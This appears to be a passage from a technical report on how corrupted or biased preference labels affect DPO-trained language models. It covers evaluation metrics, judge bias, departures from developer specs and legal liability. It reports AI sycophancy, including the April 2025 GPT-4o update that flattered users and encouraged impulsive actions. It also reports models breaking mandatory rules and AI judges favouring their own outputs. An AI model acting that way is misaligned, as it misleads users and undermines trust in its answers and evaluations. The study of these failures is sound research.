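|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 73% | 64% | 38% |
| Accuracy on careful held-out labels | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Log-loss on careful held-out labels | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| KL divergence from the careful model | 0 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Win rate against the careful model, careful judge | 50% | 48% | 42% |
| Win rate against the careful model, biased judge | 50% | 51% | 54% |

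### Win rates, accuracy and distance

The win rate is the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of prompts. It assesses the answers a model writes, so it can detect changes that tests on fixed responses miss. With 2,000 prompts and few ties, its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

Researchers often plot the win rate or a similar score against the share of flipped labels. A flat line can mean either that the method is robust or that the labels had little effect in the first place. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained Zephyr-7B with DPO on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences and flipped up to 75% of them. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, the model scored 6.99 with no flips, 7.08 with 50% and 6.98 with 75%.

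DPO cannot have learned the true preferences from labels flipped at 50% or 75%. The starting model already scored 6.75, so training on the original labels added only 0.24 points. A flat score across flip rates is evidence of robustness only if training on the original labels clearly helps and flipping half of them removes the benefit.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is the share of pairs in which the model's margin favours the labelled response. It is easy to compute and needs no judge, but it doesn't measure the size of the margin. In the table, random flips shrink the margin without affecting accuracy, but they do change log-loss, the average of −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Even a perfect model reaches only 73% accuracy here, because careful annotators sometimes prefer B.

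If the held-out labels share the training labels' bias, a model that learns the bias will have higher accuracy than one that doesn't. On labels from the biased annotators, the biased model in the table would score 62% and the careful one 38%.

Another approach is to measure how far the corrupted model has moved from the clean one. Yang and colleagues calculated their KL distances over a set C(x) of candidate responses to each prompt:

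$$D = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{y\in C(x)} \pi_{\text{clean}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clean}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{corrupt}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This measure can detect changes that nobody thought to look for, but it does not show whether they are good or bad. A model that chose A 81% of the time would be as far from the careful model as the one trained on random flips. If the original labels are biased, a model that reproduces the bias perfectly has a distance of zero. Two training runs on the same labels can also differ, so researchers need to measure the distance between such runs before they interpret any other distance.

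### Errors of scale and direction

In simulations, researchers know the true preference and can compare it with the learned one directly. Luo and colleagues represent each as a list of weights on response features, θ* for the true preference and θ̂ for the estimate, and calculate two errors:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert}{\lVert\theta^*\rVert}, \qquad \text{angle error} = \arccos\frac{\hat\theta\cdot\theta^*}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert\,\lVert\theta^*\rVert}$$

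Suppose the true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for agreement. The estimates (0.57, 0) and (1, 0.43) both have a relative error of 0.43. The first has an angle error of zero and ranks every pair correctly. The second has an angle error of 0.41 radians and misranks about 13% of pairs, if the differences between responses are spread evenly over all directions.

A developer can offset a pure error of scale by lowering β, but no value of β corrects an error of direction. Lowering β works because multiplying every reward by 0.57 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 0.57.

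Tests that combine the two errors can therefore mislead. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, the best methods reduced the average relative error from DPO's 0.63 to below 0.40. The average angle error stayed between 0.37 and 0.39 for every method, so the best methods barely improved the ranking of responses.

### Flagging suspect labels

Some methods also mark labels as probably wrong. Three rates describe how well they do this:

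- The detection rate is the share of flipped labels that the method flags.
- The false-flag rate, or swamping rate, is the share of correct labels that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged labels that really are flipped.

If a share η of labels flip, the detection rate is d and the false-flag rate is s, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\eta d}{\eta d + (1-\eta)s}$$

A method that flags 90% of flipped labels and 10% of unflipped ones has a precision of 50% when 10% of labels are flipped, but only 16% when 2% are.

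A method can detect most flipped labels and still wrongly flag many correct ones. When Luo and colleagues simulated flips only on clear comparisons, PLC-DPO detected 99% of them, and a simpler method that discards badly fitting pairs detected 94%. But only 35% of PLC-DPO's flags were correct, compared with 95% for the simpler method.

In real data, researchers know which labels they flipped but not which were already wrong. If a method correctly flags an existing error, the test therefore counts it as a false positive. And if most annotators share a bias, a method that treats the majority's labels as correct may flag the careful minority's labels. A test with random flips would not reveal this.

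### Pairs that differ in one feature

To test for a named bias, researchers can compare two versions of a response that differ only in the relevant feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration is the share in which it disagrees with the human majority:

$$\text{skew} = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac1N\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i>0]-h_i\big|$$

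Here Δsᵢ is the difference in the model's scores, and hᵢ is 1 if most people prefer the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose people and a model each choose the version with more jargon in 50 of 100 pairs. Both have a skew of 50%, but if they never choose it in the same pair, miscalibration is 100%.

For a DPO model, the score can be its implied reward. This reflects only what DPO changed, whereas the response's probability also reflects the reference policy. But a bias can appear in the implied rewards without much effect on the model's answers, as with Markdown in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues.

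Counting the feature in new answers therefore helps as well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) compares sample answers from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 before and after DPO on a reward model's labels. After DPO, the answers were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. Such counts do not require a judge, but they do not show how much of a feature is appropriate.

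Repeating a test after each stage of training can show which stage introduced a bias. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) finds that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's bias towards harmless options was flat until the DPO stage, then rose sharply. In Olmo 3 32B Think, which was also trained with DPO, the bias stayed near its starting level throughout training. The Think model's preference pairs ranked the quality of reasoning rather than an assistant's behaviour, so the preference data are a more likely cause of the rise than DPO itself.

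### Length-controlled win rates

AI judges tend to favour long answers, which can make a verbose model look better than it is. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline model it competes against. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{s.d.}}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

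Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities then gives the corrected figure. Suppose an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, φ is 0.8 and the other terms are zero. The judge would choose the longer answer 65% of the time, but the corrected figure is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the length-control correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%. The correction also increased the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation is weaker evidence that the length bias has gone, because Arena users also tend to choose longer answers.

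AlpacaEval's length correction needs both short and long answers from each model to estimate the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that AlpacaEval does not check that a model has given both, so the estimate may be poor for a model that always gives long answers. The correction can also remove credit for useful detail. Because it adjusts the score and not the model, developers still need to report the average length of the answers.

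### Adding a user's opinion

Sycophancy tests usually compare a neutral question with the same question plus a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues define a model's sycophancy as its average rate of agreement on prompts that express a false belief:

$$S(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{false}}\big[P_{y\sim\pi}(y \text{ agrees with the user})\big]$$

The neutral version shows how often the model would have made the same mistake without the user's opinion. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time when asked neutrally, and 35% of the time when the user adds, "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure," the user's opinion accounts for the increase of 25 percentage points.

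To find DPO's contribution, the developer must run the same test on the reference policy. If the opinion raises the DPO model's error rate by 25 points and the reference policy's by 20, DPO added 5 points. This comparison matters because *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that models already had most of their measured sycophancy before preference training.

The test also needs prompts in which the user is right, since a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise get a perfect score. It works best for questions with a known answer and is harder to apply to personal advice and moral claims.

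### Results by subgroup

An overall win rate can hide poor performance on a small group of prompts because it is a weighted average, W = Σ w_g W_g, where w_g is group g's share of the prompts and W_g is its win rate. Suppose a model wins 55% of comparisons on ordinary prompts, which make up 95% of the total, but only 20% on the remaining prompts, where a user states a false medical belief. Its overall win rate is 53%, which looks like an improvement.

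Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average over all prompts. In Shapira and colleagues' best-of-N experiment, sycophancy rose on some prompts and fell on others, so the average could have shown almost no change.

Small groups need extra prompts. In the medical example, a test with 2,000 prompts would include only 100 about false medical beliefs, and the win rate on those would have a standard error of 4 points. Researchers should also choose the groups in advance, because searching many groups will usually turn up a few large differences by chance.

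### When the judge shares the bias

A judge with the same bias as the training labels will reward the model for learning it. Suppose two models choose between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The biased model agrees with probability p_b and the careful model with probability p_c. The judge prefers the agreeing answer with probability q, and identical answers count as ties. The biased model's win rate is

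$$W = \tfrac12 + (p_b-p_c)\big(q-\tfrac12\big)$$

If the biased model agrees more often, it wins whenever q is above one half, however harmful the agreement is. In the opening table, p_b is 62% and p_c is 27%. The careful judge has a q of 27% and gives the biased model a win rate of 42%, while the biased judge has a q of 62% and gives it 54%. Using more prompts would reduce the random error in the 54% figure but not the error caused by the judge's bias.

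In 2024, Devanathan and colleagues compared a DPO model trained on human preferences with one trained on GPT-4 Turbo preferences. The GPT-4-trained model scored higher on MT-Bench, by 6.99 to 6.72. GPT-4 was also the judge, so they suspected that the scores were biased in that model's favour and asked three colleagues to compare the answers without knowing which model had written them. A majority of the three preferred the GPT-4-trained model on 63 of 160 items and the human-trained model on 46, with 51 ties.

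The human check matched the AI judge's result, but it is weak evidence. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 63 to 46 would occur about one time in ten. People can also share an AI judge's preference for length or formatting. When the team used IPO instead of DPO, the human-trained model scored higher, although both IPO models scored well below the starting model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the problem more systematically. They trained pairs of models on data from different AI systems, then had each system judge both models. For one model in the pair, the leakage score is

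$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W_{\text{own}}+W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

where W_own is its win rate when the system that supplied its training data is the judge, and W_other is its win rate under the other system. The published score averages this figure over both models.

The average score was 23.6% for two Mistral-7B models fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. When the two systems only labelled preference pairs for DPO, the average was 5.2%. If a model's average win rate is 50%, a score of 5.2% means it wins 52.6% of comparisons when its own labeller is the judge and 47.4% when the other is. This difference is enough to reverse a close result, though it comes from a single pair of labellers.

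Leakage was smaller when the judge was a different model from the same family, and on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics. Much of the leakage seems to come from style. In a separate test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic cues reduced one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) supports this explanation. Ten models rated sets of story constraints, which contain no writing style, and did not favour their own selections when the source was hidden. But they scored selections higher when these were labelled as their own and lower when labelled as another model's, even when the labels were false. An evaluator should therefore hide the source of each answer, but this will not remove a preference for a familiar style.

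Using a judge from another company does not solve the problem either. The leakage score measures how two judges differ, so a bias they share cancels out. The three AI judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but on average they chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) proposes looking at shared errors instead of assuming that separate models are independent. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of items and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the second judge is a much weaker check than it seems.

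### Why random flips are a weak test of bias

Researchers most commonly test robustness by flipping preference labels at random, because this is easy and they know exactly which labels changed. But random flips mainly weaken a preference, while a systematic bias can reverse it. A method can therefore pass the random-flip test by restoring the strength of a preference without having to correct its direction. Success also depends on most labels being right in every part of the data, which may not be true under a systematic bias.

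Researchers usually compare the corrected model with one trained on the original labels, but this baseline may itself be biased. If the original labels already favour flattery, both models can learn to flatter, and the comparison will show no loss. Adding more random flips cannot reveal this bias, because the baseline shares it.

### A protocol for both kinds of error

A better test would include both random and systematic label errors and compare the results with an outside standard. The following design uses a bias towards agreement, but it would also work for length or another feature.

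Developers should build an anchor set, a separate set of response pairs labelled by people with the time and expertise to check the answers. Several people should label each pair, with ties allowed. These labellers should not have labelled the training data or written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge responses to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they may share a mistaken belief expressed in the prompt. The set should include extra pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other disagrees. With 400 such pairs, the 95% margin of error for a preference rate is about 5 percentage points. Developers should use one part of the set for tuning and keep another for the final test.

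Experts should relabel a sample of the training pairs to measure the existing bias. The developer should also test whether irrelevant features predict the labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that if one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, any consistent difference between the two models' responses can become a systematic bias.

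**3. Experiments should corrupt labels in controlled ways.** They should test each type of flip at several rates. For a fair comparison, random and one-sided flips should affect the same kinds of pairs and change the same number of labels.

| Training labels | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Measures the bias already present |
| Random flips at 10%, 20% and 30% | Tests for loss of useful preferences |
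| Random flips at 50% | Checks that the measures respond when labels carry no information |
| Flips towards agreement, three doses | Tests for growing sycophancy |
| Flips away from agreement, three doses | Tests for needless contradiction |

The last row matters because a method that simply penalises agreement would do well in the row above it.

A dose is easier to interpret as a reward bonus for agreement. When two responses are equally good, flipping a share d of the labels against agreement makes annotators appear to give agreement a bonus of log[(1 + d)/(1 − d)]. A dose of 20% corresponds to a bonus of 0.41, which multiplies the optimal policy's odds of agreement by 58 when β = 0.1.

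**4. Every run should use the same reference policy and training budget**, and each condition should be run with at least three random seeds. Ferrara and colleagues also started from a reference policy that used each group of names equally often, so any later imbalance came from preference training. Where that is impossible, the developer should subtract the reference policy's bias.

**5. Choosing the judge with the anchor set.** The judge should play no part in labelling the training data, and it should match the experts on pairs that differ only in agreement. It should see answers in random order and without model names. If no AI judge passes, experts should compare the final answers. A small bias may be correctable. Li and colleagues used held-out human labels to adjust an AI judge's scores, which cut their measure of favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the judge's instructions or paraphrasing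 the answers did not help.

**6. Plotting the dose–response curves.** The curves should show accuracy and log-loss on the anchor set, win rate, answer length, and agreement with true and with false claims, all broken down by subgroup. If a dose of 40% raises DPO's rate of agreement with false claims from 12% to 24%, but a corrected method's only from 12% to 15%, the correction has prevented three quarters of the increase. A model unaffected by its labels would also have a flat curve, so the method must improve on the reference policy with no added errors.

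With three seeds, the table's eleven conditions require 33 training runs for each method. A developer could run them all on a small model and repeat only the most informative ones at full size, but the effects may differ between model sizes.

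## How can a trained model depart from its developer's written rules?

A developer's behaviour specification describes how a model should behave, but DPO learns only from preference pairs, whose labels determine which responses training makes more likely. If the specification requires the model to correct a user's mistake, but 62% of the labels favour the response that agrees with the user, the model learns to agree.

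OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. The document combines hard rules, which neither users nor business customers can override, with defaults that they can (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). A user can get a harsher tone, for example, but not help making a bomb. Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, while Anthropic writes its constitution mainly for Claude.

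Neither company claims that its models follow the rules perfectly. OpenAI's rules usually describe behaviour that it expects its models to reach within three months, so training can lag behind a new rule. OpenAI also acknowledges that training can teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules, and that no training process covers every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers in other situations. Biased labels are therefore only one possible reason for a model to break a published rule.

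### Annotators apply guidelines loosely

To choose between two responses using written principles, an annotator has to interpret the request, decide which principles apply and resolve any conflict between them, as *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) describes. A DPO dataset records the choice but not these judgements. If annotators regularly put helpfulness above caution, the model learns that priority even if the written principles don't rank the two.

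Some developers give annotators very little guidance. HH-RLHF's creators, quoted by Buyl and colleagues, largely let crowdworkers use "their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful. To compare such labels with written principles, Buyl and colleagues took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project on public input into chatbot rules, and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better fitted each principle.

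When at least one principle favoured one response in a pair and none favoured the other, human annotators still chose the response that no principle favoured in 28.9% of pairs in the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The annotators weren't working from these principles, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs, so the figures don't show how often annotators break rules they have been given.

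These choices only weaken the preference for the response that fits the principles if they are scattered at random, but they could reverse that preference for one kind of request if they are concentrated on it. Two reward models that the team trained on HH-RLHF favoured the response that fit the principles less well in 21.8% and 22.9% of these pairs. Those rates should have been lower if the reward models had averaged out random errors. This suggests that some of the annotators' departures from the principles were systematic, although errors by the reward models or GPT-4o could also explain the result.

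### Rules conflict or leave gaps

Even careful annotators can disagree when the rules give no clear answer. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases in OpenAI's Model Spec. They had AI models write requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. Twelve models answered the requests, and an AI grader scored how strongly each answer favoured each value.

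Three AI judges then read the whole Model Spec and checked answers from five OpenAI models. An answer failed if most of the judges considered it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were most alike, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. When very different answers all fail, the rules may not allow an acceptable one. For example, if someone asks for risky information that has a plausible use in research, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions. The team designed the requests to cause conflicts, so these rates do not measure how often conflicts occur in ordinary use.

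The rules can also leave several answers equally acceptable. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges passed every answer. If a DPO dataset paired a bare refusal with one that also suggested other ways to stay safe, the label would depend on the annotator's own taste because these rules don't favour either answer.

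The three judges often interpreted the same rule differently. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, the model wrote a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had requested. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because omitting well-established science conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. Both readings are defensible, but they would produce different preference labels.

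### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

Users' ratings can also determine how a model applies written rules. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model much more sycophantic, although the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy.

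OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned its models on example responses, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals. In choosing and weighting these signals, OpenAI considered whether answers were correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and popular with users.

OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

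A simple example shows how adding a signal can reverse a preference. Let w be the weight on user ratings, and let the primary signal have the remaining weight:

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the correction leads by 1 − 2.5w points. It leads by 0.25 when w is 0.3 but trails by 0.25 when w is 0.5, even though the primary signal's scores haven't changed. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave each signal.

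Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its offline evaluations looked fine, and in A/B tests the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The company launched the update because of the positive user signals, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

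The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the behaviour did not meet its expectations. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

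OpenAI acknowledged that its evaluations had missed behaviour the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good.

The case is limited evidence about DPO and can't show how far a given number of biased pairs would move a DPO model. OpenAI used reinforcement learning with several reward signals and blamed a combination of changes. It did not publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. A thumbs-up also rates a single response, whereas DPO trains on comparisons between responses.

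Users can approve of behaviour that the developer's rules discourage, and tests based on their approval can miss the problem. A developer that built DPO pairs from user votes and then tested the model with more votes would run this risk. DPO has no reward weights to adjust, but changing the share of pairs from each source has a similar effect. If expert labels favour a correction and user votes favour flattery on the same kind of request, adding enough user votes will reverse the preference in the combined data.

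Memory can also increase sycophancy without further training. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed directly before the user's message. A matching profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

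In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits that personalisation in ChatGPT should never override principles above the "guideline" level. Guidelines cover matters such as tone, while truthfulness has a higher level. The results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a developer needs to test its rules with personalisation switched on. They do not show that ChatGPT's memory breaks OpenAI's commitment, because the researchers used invented users and supplied the profiles themselves.

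### How closely do models follow published rules?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed that a developer's model should, at a minimum, follow the developer's own rules as judged by a model from the same developer. They used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts for rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and kept 20 prompts per rule, or 2,360 in total. Anthropic's model complied in 81.6% of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9% and Google's in 64%.

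These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies because the documents contain different rules, and Google's came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The team also chose prompts that would produce a range of good and bad responses, so the rates do not estimate compliance in everyday use.

A low score can also reflect a badly worded rule. One of OpenAI's rules told the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer about its lack of expertise. The judges failed responses that explained how to perform CPR, even though CPR could save someone's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording instead of its purpose.

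OpenAI has since released its own test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). It has 596 prompts covering 225 specific requirements in the text-only parts of the Model Spec, each with a short explanation of what compliance means for that prompt. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median grade is 6 or 7. The compliance rate was 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%.

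Part of the improvement over GPT-4o is unsurprising, because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training its older models. The highest-scoring model was also the grader and could have favoured its own answers. Each requirement has fewer than three prompts on average, so a model could fail every prompt for one requirement and lose only about half a percentage point overall. A high total score therefore does not rule out a serious problem with a single behaviour such as sycophancy.

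The prompts are also simple and not adversarial. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted individual rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, Claude's constitution and other documents. They tested models on each rule with four prompts of increasing pressure: a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an adversarial request. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the responses. The table covers rules with mandatory wording, such as "must" or "shall", in each model's own specification.

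| Model | Responses that broke a mandatory rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 88 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 3 of 87 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 160 | 36.2% |

Much of this gap comes from differences between the documents. The two Claude models had violation rates of 19.5% and 19.1% on the mandatory rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. The tested version of GPT-4o was also 16 months older than the edition of the Model Spec used, so OpenAI could not have trained it on that text. The newer GPT-5.5 closed only part of the gap with the Claude models. In a smaller set of tests, it broke 31.7% of the mandatory rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o and 22.0% and 23.2% for the Claude models.

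The choice of judge changed the rates but had little effect on the ranking. When Rhodes and Singer had two other companies' models judge a sample of the same responses, GPT-4o's violation rate on its own mandatory rules was 22.5% with one and 42.5% with the other. The extraction process also tended to drop qualifications from the rules, which made violations look more common than they were.

GPT-4o's overall compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 lower for adversarial requests than for direct ones, while the Claude models' scores did not fall. A test with only everyday prompts would not show this difference.

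When Anthropic releases a model, it now reports how well the model follows its constitution. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high. A month earlier, it had found that Claude Sonnet 5 followed the constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 and was much less sycophantic, but slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer that measured only sycophancy would have missed that side effect.

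None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference labels, which would require the same rule-based test before and after DPO.

### Building preference pairs from written rules

A developer can try to bring the two statements of its intentions together by using the written rules to label the pairs. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which it has used since 2023, is the best-known example. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the original method produces preference labels:

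1. The model writes two responses to a prompt.
2. The system picks one rule at random from the constitution.
3. An AI judge decides which response follows that rule better.
4. The dataset records the judge's choice as the preferred response.

Anthropic originally used these judgements for reinforcement learning, but the resulting pairs have the form that DPO needs. Its current process also uses Claude to rank possible responses according to the constitution. A developer could turn such a ranking into DPO pairs by treating the higher-ranked response in each pair as preferred.

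Picking rules at random can set priorities that nobody chose, because the outcome depends on how many rules favour each side. In the medical example, the rules on accuracy and on referring people to experts favour seeing a doctor, while the rule on reducing anxiety favours reassurance. If the system picks each rule equally often and the judge applies it correctly, two thirds of the labels favour the doctor. This gives a margin of 0.69, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the optimal odds of this answer by 1,024. If the developer adds a rule about being supportive, and the judge takes it to favour reassurance, the labels split evenly and DPO learns no preference.

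The judge also has to interpret each rule. In a study by He and colleagues, five open models checked responses from 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's earlier constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of cases. The judges tended to read rules broadly, but this varied by model and by rule.

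The team measured disagreement with entropy, where p(y) is the share of judges that reach verdict y:

$$D = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

The result is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 0.67 when they split three to two. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement usually fell when the team told every judge to interpret the rule the same way, for example by its narrow wording or its broad purpose. Rewriting unclear rules also reduced disagreement.

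Entropy would also be zero if every judge read the CPR rule too narrowly, so clearer wording helps only if it leads the judges to the meaning the developer intended.

A judge's detailed instructions can add their own bias, as in the reinforcement-learning experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, and a short training run may not reveal it. The gap in inappropriate agreement between models trained to satisfy a value and those trained on its opposite was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and 1.7 points after 500, a little over half its final size.

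The people responsible for the rules could supply the trusted labels for a correction such as Debiased DPO. If they also recorded which rule decided each pair, the developer could see which rules the judge misreads. Where they disagree, they would first need to clarify the rule or decide which rule takes priority.

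## What legal liability follows when behaviour departs from stated rules?

When a model breaks a rule in its behaviour specification, the developer is liable only if the departure fits an existing legal theory, such as deception, product defect or negligence, because the specification itself is not a law. These theories require different proof, and most don't require anyone to examine preference labels.

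Nearly all the American claims are still allegations. When Iowa sought approval to hire outside lawyers for a possible case against OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General called the claims novel and said they had "not been litigated to judgment in any court". None of the cases below depends on whether a model was trained with DPO. Most concern ChatGPT, and OpenAI has said it trained GPT-4o with reinforcement learning.

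### When is a public statement deceptive?

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can sue companies that mislead consumers. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, which many states follow, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. State attorneys general usually don't have to show that a particular consumer relied on the claim, but private plaintiffs often do. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, a private plaintiff who sues over a misleading statement must show that they relied on it and lost money or property.

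The usual defence is that the statement was "puffery", a boast or aspiration too vague for anyone to prove false. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes statements that range from vague to specific. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" is close to an aspiration. Chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" is a boast, though it suggests a level of reliability. OpenAI also told parents in LinkedIn advertising that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" and parental controls, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. That claim is more specific, because a court can check whether the protections exist and whether they are always on.

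A company that makes a factual claim also implies that it has a reasonable basis for it. The FTC applied this principle to DoNotPay, alleging that the company advertised a "robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that advertised a model as free of flattery without testing for it.

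Most rules in a behaviour specification describe what a model should do, which makes them harder to treat as factual claims. OpenAI also qualifies its Model Spec by explaining that training can lag behind the rules. Someone who read that qualification could hardly take a rule against sycophancy as a promise that ChatGPT never flatters anyone.

Statements about the developer's own conduct are easier to test. If a company says that it checks every model against its rules before release and it doesn't, the statement is false however well the model behaves. OpenAI's commitment that personalisation will never override its higher-level principles is also more specific than a general aim. A published compliance rate, such as the 89% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 Thinking, is a factual claim about a test, and could mislead if a company presented it as the rate in everyday use.

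It is also hard to show that the promise was material, because few consumers read a behaviour specification before they open a chatbot. A state has a stronger case if the company repeats the promise in its advertising.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

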